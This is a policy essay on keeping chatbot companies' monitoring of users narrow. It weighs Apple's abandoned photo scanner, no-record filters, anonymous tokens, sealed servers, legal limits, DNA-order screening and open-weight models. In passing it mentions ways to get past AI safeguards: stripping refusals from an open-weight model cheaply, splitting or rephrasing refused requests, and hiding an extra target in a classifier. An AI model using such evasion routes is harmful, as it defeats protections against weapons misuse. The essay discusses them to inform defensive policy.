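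The study would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3.3-point rise in avoidance of a sensitive subject, the size of the effect in Kazakhstan. This assumes that 30 per cent of people avoid the subject anyway. With 500 in each group, the study could reliably detect only a rise of about eight points or more. The difference between the narrow and the verified promise might be half as large as Karpa's effect, and detecting it would then take roughly four times as many people as detecting the full effect.

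The researchers should also check whether participants saw and understood the notices. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a trial of other kinds of chatbot notice. In one group, 79.1 per cent correctly recalled a disclosure about the chatbot's intent to persuade. In the group that saw no label, 29.5 per cent reported having seen one saying they were talking to an AI. A promise of narrow monitoring could fail because people didn't believe it or because they missed or misunderstood it, and a company would need to know which. Asking participants beforehand what they knew about monitoring would show whether the promise reassures people like the campaigner but alarms people like her neighbour.

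If the narrow promise brought people's behaviour close to the comparison group's, companies would have a strong reason to limit their monitoring and say so. If only the verified promise had this effect, that alone would justify outside inspection. If neither did, the best explanation might be that any prominent reminder of monitoring makes people cautious, as Penney's theory predicts.

The trial shouldn't recruit people in a suicidal or violent crisis, because a notice that frightened them into silence could lead to a death. Clinicians could instead ask patients already in treatment what they tell chatbots and what they would stop sharing under each policy. The patients would only be reporting what they intend to do, with all the weaknesses of Stoycheff's study, but they would have someone to talk to as they answered.

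## Ways to keep monitoring narrow

Limits on monitoring have to work against both people who break the rules, as FBI staff did, and governments that change the rules, as Canada's did. Most of the limits that engineers and lawyers have proposed work fairly well against rule-breakers, but few would work against a government that can pass a law or declare an emergency.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

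In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would scan for images of child sexual abuse. The plan is the best available test of a promise to search for one thing only, because almost nobody defends such images, Apple assigned some of its best engineers to the design, and it said publicly that it would refuse any government's demand to search for other images.

The phone would turn each photo into a short code and compare it with a list of codes for known abuse images. The method, called NeuralHash, gives near-identical pictures the same code. It would check only photos being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, so people could avoid the check by not storing photos there. A code could go on the list only if child-protection organisations in two jurisdictions had both supplied it. Cryptography would hide the matches from Apple until about 30 photos on one device had matched. Apple's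 servers would then run a second comparison, and an employee would review low-resolution copies before the company reported anyone.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argued that this design could not guarantee that monitoring would stay narrow. Users can't tell from a code what picture it represents, and nobody can publish the pictures for them to check, because possessing them is a crime. Someone could therefore add a photo of a protest leader to the list without users noticing.

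They described several ways to do it. A government could order the organisation that compiles the list to add the photo, or a spy could bribe or hack its staff. An attacker could also alter a real abuse image so that its code matched a photo of the Tiananmen Square protests. An auditor who inspected the list would then find only abuse images. In Apple's design, the employee who reviewed the matches would presumably notice that they showed a protest, so this trick would also need a cooperative reviewer.

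Abelson and colleagues thought the two-jurisdiction rule was weak because allied governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could submit the same images. Apple could also drop the rule under pressure, or lower the threshold of 30 matches. It had given way to governments before, when it moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Filters had also been used to search for hidden targets. From 2009 China required new computers to carry Green Dam, which was advertised as a pornography filter but also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong" (a banned spiritual movement) and reported them to the authorities.

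Levy and Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence writing in a personal capacity, gave the most detailed reply in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They called the problem of a changing list "relatively simple to fix". They proposed that child-protection groups around the world keep one consistent list, that cryptography be used to show that the databases in use matched it, and that auditors inspect the images privately. They conceded that the legal and policy problems were probably harder, but thought these could be solved too.

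Levy and Robinson also had evidence of what is at stake. In 2021 Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the American clearing house that collects companies' findings, and passed 20,038 of them to local police. That year, police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people for offences related to child abuse and safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson could not say how many of these outcomes resulted from the reports.

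Their fix protects well against a corrupt employee, whose altered list would no longer match everyone else's, but not against a parliament that orders a second list. According to Abelson and colleagues, Britain, Australia and the European Union already had laws that could make companies change what they scan for. A public record of the list would at least expose the change, unless the same law required secrecy.

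Apple delayed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) describes a letter Apple sent to a child-safety group the following year to explain its decision. In a passage a reader quotes below the article, Apple asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for "political activity or religious persecution". Two years earlier, Apple had said it would refuse to make such changes.

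Apple has remained under pressure to scan since it abandoned its scanner. Two survivors sued for about $1.2 billion on behalf of 2,680 people, arguing that Apple had built a detection system and then shelved it. A federal judge dismissed the case in July (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit* reports that the judge relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The judge also found that no federal law required Apple to scan, and suggested that Congress could change that. West Virginia is still suing. In the state Attorney General's *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials*, JB McCuskey calls Apple's failure to use available detection technology "a choice" and notes that Apple made 267 reports in 2023 while Google made 1.47 million.

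Chatbot companies are in a weaker position than Apple was. Apple could refuse to build a scanner, but OpenAI and Anthropic already run theirs and usually receive the text in readable form. Their one advantage is that outsiders can check what a weapons filter is for, because it is legal to publish a description of forbidden chemistry but not to publish abuse images.

### Technical limits

The simplest limit is to block dangerous answers and store nothing, which is possible with a filter such as Anthropic's weapons classifier. An employee looking for the campaigner's questions about chlorine would find no record of them. A government could still order the company to start recording, but it would get only what people typed after recording began.

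This limit misses two kinds of attacker. Someone who splits a project into harmless-looking pieces, like the weapons group in Yemen, may never trigger the filter. Someone who is refused can rephrase the request 500 times, and a system with no memory treats each attempt as the first. A company could address the second kind by storing blocked exchanges, and no others, for a few days, though this wouldn't catch the group in Yemen. If the filter blocks 1 query in 2,000, the company would discard the other 1,999, and most of what it kept would concern chemistry and biology.

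Keeping all conversations for a short time is a compromise between detecting misuse and protecting privacy. A company that keeps them for 30 days can connect requests made within the same month, but not those of an attacker who waits six weeks between steps. A dishonest employee could still read a month of every user's political conversations. Deletion schedules are also easy to suspend. A court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have erased. Some regulators may want longer retention. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists reviewing usage logs and keeping them for "an appropriate duration" among the measures that governments could require of AI developers.

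Another approach lets the company read conversations without knowing whose they are. It uses blind signatures, a method cryptographers have had since the 1980s. A user's device generates a random number and disguises it mathematically. The company checks that the user has paid, then signs the disguised number. The device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number the company has never seen. When the user later submits the number and signature with a question, the company can verify its signature but can't tell which customer it signed for.

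Tokens would protect the campaigner from a subpoena for her name, unless her internet address or her own words identified her. Someone who mentions her street, her campaign and the plant next door has all but identified herself. Tokens would also seriously weaken security, because the company can't ban a person it can't recognise. It couldn't have permanently banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker or given the police a name.

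Providers can also process conversations without being able to read them. The most complete version runs the model on the user's device. De Mello Barreto mentions homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data while it stays encrypted, though this is still very slow for large models. A more practical version uses sealed servers, such as Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the servers' software, and a phone will send a request only to a server whose software appears in a public log. The server deletes the request after answering it.

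A weapons filter could run inside such a server and refuse requests without reporting them to anyone. To make the filter target protest as well, the company would have to publish new software, which researchers could examine. This is the best technical protection against a secret change, but it depends on the hardware being secure. In 2025 researchers showed that equipment costing under $1,000 could defeat the sealed areas of several leading chips if the attacker had physical access to the server, as a government that can enter the data centre would.

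Sealed processing also leaves little to give the police. Levy and Robinson make a similar point about systems that judge accounts without reading messages. Police would receive a tip that someone was probably doing something wrong, but could hardly justify an arrest without evidence or an explanation. A provider that can't read conversations can still refuse dangerous requests, but it can't responsibly report users to the police. Levy and Robinson suggest leaving disclosure to a person in the conversation, with software on a child's phone that warns of possible grooming and encourages the child to report it. This works because the child is a potential victim, but in most chatbot conversations the only person is the suspect.

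The last technical limit is to publish what the classifier looks for and let outsiders test it. Auditors have to examine the program as well as the published list because, as Abelson and colleagues warn, someone who controls the training examples can hide an extra target in a machine-learning scanner. An auditor could look for a hidden target by running thousands of questions about marches, strikes and banned books through the classifier and counting how many it flags. The company would also need to prove, perhaps by publishing a fingerprint of the file, that it uses the version the auditor tested.

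A reasonable objection to publishing the list of monitored uses is that it could help people evade detection. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) observes that restrictions often work best when few people know the details, just as speed cameras catch fewer drivers who know where they are. A company could publish the categories and show the detailed examples only to auditors. A campaigner could then see that protest isn't on the list without the company revealing which precursor chemicals are.

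### Legal limits, and where they exist

De Mello Barreto, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, outlined legal safeguards for compulsory monitoring, while noting that such extensive protection might prove unnecessary. These safeguards have not become law for chatbots, but a 2021 European Union regulation contained close equivalents for the scanning of private messages. It let messaging companies search them for child sexual abuse, which EU privacy law would otherwise have forbidden.

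| Limit | De Mello Barreto's proposal for AI | The EU's 2021 rules on messages |
|---|---|---|
| Defined target | Predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as building biological weapons | Child sexual abuse material and solicitation of children |
| Deletion | After a set period, unless a warrant preserves the data | Within 12 months of identifying suspected abuse |
| Bar on other uses | Police may use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm | Police may request the data only for child sexual abuse offences |
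| Oversight | Independent boards that watch for expansion | National data protection authorities |
| Right to sue | For users whose data someone improperly accesses or shares | For users who believe the scanning infringed their rights |
| Notice to users | Not in the proposal | A clear explanation of the scanning, and of remedies after a ban |
| Published error rates | Not in the proposal | Every year, for each technology |
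| Expiry date | Not in the proposal | August 2024 |

The regulation also allowed companies to scan text only with software that could detect patterns pointing to abuse but could not work out what a conversation was about. A person had to confirm any newly discovered material before the company reported it. These rules are stricter than any OpenAI or Anthropic has set for itself. But they cover messages between people, so they probably don't apply to conversations with a chatbot.

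Other laws give chatbot users some of the same protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits companies to using personal data for the purposes for which they collected it and lets people claim compensation, but it allows national laws to make exceptions for fighting crime. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets users sue over unlawful disclosure, though a company that relied on a warrant in good faith has a complete defence.

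The bar on other uses is the most important item in the table and the hardest to keep. De Mello Barreto would apply it even when the monitoring uncovers some other crime. If a system meant to detect biological weapons threats had found messages like those of the Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son, police could not have acted on them. Few legislators would defend such a rule after a preventable murder. A company could avoid much of this conflict by using a filter that responds only to weapons content, because such a filter would rarely flag a murder plan.

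People can't use a right to sue if they don't know that officials have read their conversations, which is why American wiretap law generally requires officials to notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days of its end. The law also makes wiretaps slow and expensive. Abelson and colleagues give an average cost of $119,000 in 2020, and regard the expense as a protection because it forces police to choose their targets. Searching stored chats costs almost nothing, so a legal limit has to restrict whom police can search.

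When the European Commission reviewed the message-scanning law in 2023, it concluded that the available data were insufficient to say whether the scanning was proportionate. Companies had measured errors in different ways, and many governments had supplied incomplete figures. A law for chatbots would need to define a false alarm and require everyone to count it the same way. For instance, a company could report how many flags its reviewers dismissed, how many bans it reversed on appeal, and how many referrals the police found groundless.

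### What happened when an expiry date arrived

An expiry date is the only legal limit aimed directly at a government that wants to keep a power. Europe has tested one with its message-scanning rules, which legislators extended once, in 2024. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) records that members rejected a further extension in March 2026 by 311 votes to 228, and the rules lapsed after 3 April.

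The rules came back within four months, on 31 July, and will last until April 2028. EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), an account by a digital rights network that opposed the law, explains how. EU governments sent the proposal back for a second reading, in which a text passes unless a majority of all members, 360 votes, rejects it. Most of those who voted, 314 to 276, chose to reject it, but more than 100 members didn't vote, which had the same effect as supporting the law.

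The new version is narrower because members added an exemption for end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) confirms that the exemption became law. The lapse helped make this possible. According to a document from the Council of the EU (2026), an expired regulation cannot be extended, so governments had to adopt the whole text again.

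Opponents therefore gained a pause and a concession from the expiry date, but it didn't stop a determined majority of governments. It would be stronger if renewal always required a majority of votes in favour, so that absences had the same effect as votes against. For chatbots, the law should also make companies delete the data they hold when the power lapses. Otherwise they could keep the data and search it if the power were renewed.

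### Protection that watches users less

An attacker needs more than dangerous advice. Anderljung and Hazell describe researchers who changed a drug-discovery program to reward toxicity. Running on a 2015 laptop, it generated designs for more than 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours. Somebody would still have to make one, and Anderljung and Hazell think controls on making the chemicals probably matter more than controls on the AI. They suggest requiring companies that synthesise chemicals to screen their orders.

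Biology has a similar checkpoint. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies, many of which compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. Screening covers a few laboratory purchases instead of a billion people's conversations, and a DNA order doesn't reveal the buyer's politics.

Rules on screening DNA orders are patchy. Under an American framework from 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed that deadline. British guidance published in October 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, as part of a wider biotechnology law. Small machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory could bypass screening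 unless manufacturers build it into them.

Tests show that screening can fail badly but also improve quickly. In an FBI-approved experiment, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists used AI to redesign known toxins so that screening software would not recognise them. Many of the designs got through at first. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. These tests measured detection, so they can't show how many attacks screening prevents.

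Vetted access applies the same idea to AI. A company withholds its most dangerous capabilities from ordinary accounts and gives them to people who prove who they are and why they need them, as OpenAI does for security researchers. The company then doesn't need to check most users' identities or keep their chats for long. But someone who passes vetting can still misuse the access. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked with anthrax at an army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

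Vetting also creates identity records. The main industry group for DNA synthesis has its members keep customer and order records for at least eight years. An AI company that checks passports holds a list of people with unusual skills, which a government could demand if it wanted to find hackers who help dissidents. The list is short, which limits the danger, and companies could reduce the danger further with a version of the blind signature, in which a university certifies that someone is a working biologist and the AI company never learns the name. But companies would then find it harder to trace a biologist who misused the access.

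The remaining option is to make attacks do less damage, which requires no information about chatbot users. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone in the city had fallen ill with it, and the health service offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in London aged one to nine. Testing sewage from a large district can reveal an outbreak without identifying any patient. The same system would help after a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or an attack by someone who had never used a chatbot.

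Software can become safer in a similar way. Google began writing new parts of Android, its phone operating system, in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. The share of Android's security flaws caused by these errors fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. AI can speed this up, since software owners can use the same models as attackers to find flaws first. These defences reduce the need for monitoring but don't remove it, because they take time. Many hospitals run equipment that nobody will update for years, and a new pathogen could spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine.

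### Attackers who leave

An attacker who expects a company to monitor its users can switch to an open-weight model, whose built-in refusals are easy to remove. In 2023 researchers removed most of these refusals from a large Meta model for less than $200. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind.

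This weakens monitoring, as the earlier false-alarm calculations show. In the invented example with one planner per million users, about 12 innocent people remained flagged for each planner after human review. Suppose two-thirds of the planners move to open-weight models and everyone else stays. The company still flags 12,000 innocent people but finds only 342 planners instead of 1,026, so it now flags 35 innocent people for each planner it finds. The planners who leave are probably the more careful and capable ones.

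Defenders of monitoring point out that many criminals are careless. The two men in OpenAI's publicised cases typed their threats into ChatGPT using accounts traceable to them. Anderljung and Hazell argue that reducing the number of people who can cause harm is worthwhile even if some evade the restriction. Defenders also argue that if attackers have to wait a few months for an unmonitored equivalent of a new model, software companies can use that time to fix the flaws it can find. That argument is weaker for biology, where better defences take years.

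De Mello Barreto points out that users can also move between monitored companies after a ban, and suggests a central reporting system through which developers could warn each other. This would help against someone who opens accounts at one company after another. But a user banned by mistake at one company would be excluded from all of them, and a government would have a single list to ask for. The system also wouldn't prevent misuse of open-weight models, which have no operator to warn.

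A better response may be to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In 2025 O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the data used to train a small open-weight model. The model lost little general ability, and attempts to teach it the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text largely failed. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the method works better against a novice than against an expert who can find and supply that information. The method also depends on developers choosing to use it, including developers whom the government that wants it cannot compel.

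Who leaves a monitored app also matters politically. Someone planning a chemical attack has a strong reason to learn how to run an open-weight model. A retired teacher organising a march has broken no law, sees no reason to hide, and will probably stay on the familiar app. As attackers leave, a broad monitor becomes less useful for its original purpose but remains just as useful for finding the teacher. A filter that stores nothing avoids this problem because it holds no record of her.

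### What survives a hostile government

The table ranks the measures by how much they would still protect people if a government wanted to use AI companies against its opponents and could change the law.

| Measure, strongest first | What the government could obtain at once | What it would have to do to get more |
|---|---|---|
| Safer software, vaccines and sewage testing | Nothing about chatbot users | Set up monitoring from nothing |
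| Weapons filter that keeps no record | No past conversations | Order the company to start recording |
| Processing the provider can't read | Very little, unless it can break the hardware | Order a redesign |
| Anonymous tokens | Stored conversations without names, though some reveal the writer | Order real-name accounts |
| Vetting for a few dangerous capabilities | The names of vetted specialists | Extend identity checks to everyone |
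| Short retention | The last few weeks of conversations | Order the company to stop deleting |
| Published targets and outside audits | Whatever the company stores | Add a target, openly or under a secrecy order |
| Legal bars, oversight boards and a right to sue | Whatever the company stores, once the law changes | Win a vote or declare an emergency |
| A company's own promise | Whatever the company stores | Put pressure on the company |

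The legal limits rank low because this test assumes that the government can rewrite them. If the test assumed an official who breaks the rules instead, they would rank near the top, along with audits. They would also rank higher in a country where a constitution protects them and judges enforce it. Legal and technical limits can also support each other. A law that bans companies from storing unflagged conversations has a lasting effect even if a later parliament repeals it, because repeal can't restore what the companies have already deleted.

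Ranking these methods by usefulness against attackers would give a very different order. The filter that keeps no records misses patient attackers, and anonymous tokens protect attackers who return after a ban. To catch either kind, a company has to keep data that a government could later demand.

Even if a company can't read its users' data now, a change in the rules can expose data they store later. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups that Apple itself couldn't open. The law barred Apple from confirming the order, and the public learned of it from the press. In February Apple stopped offering that encryption to new users in Britain. Apple still couldn't read the backups that people had already encrypted, but it could read those of anyone in Britain who signed up afterwards, and hand them over if it received a warrant.
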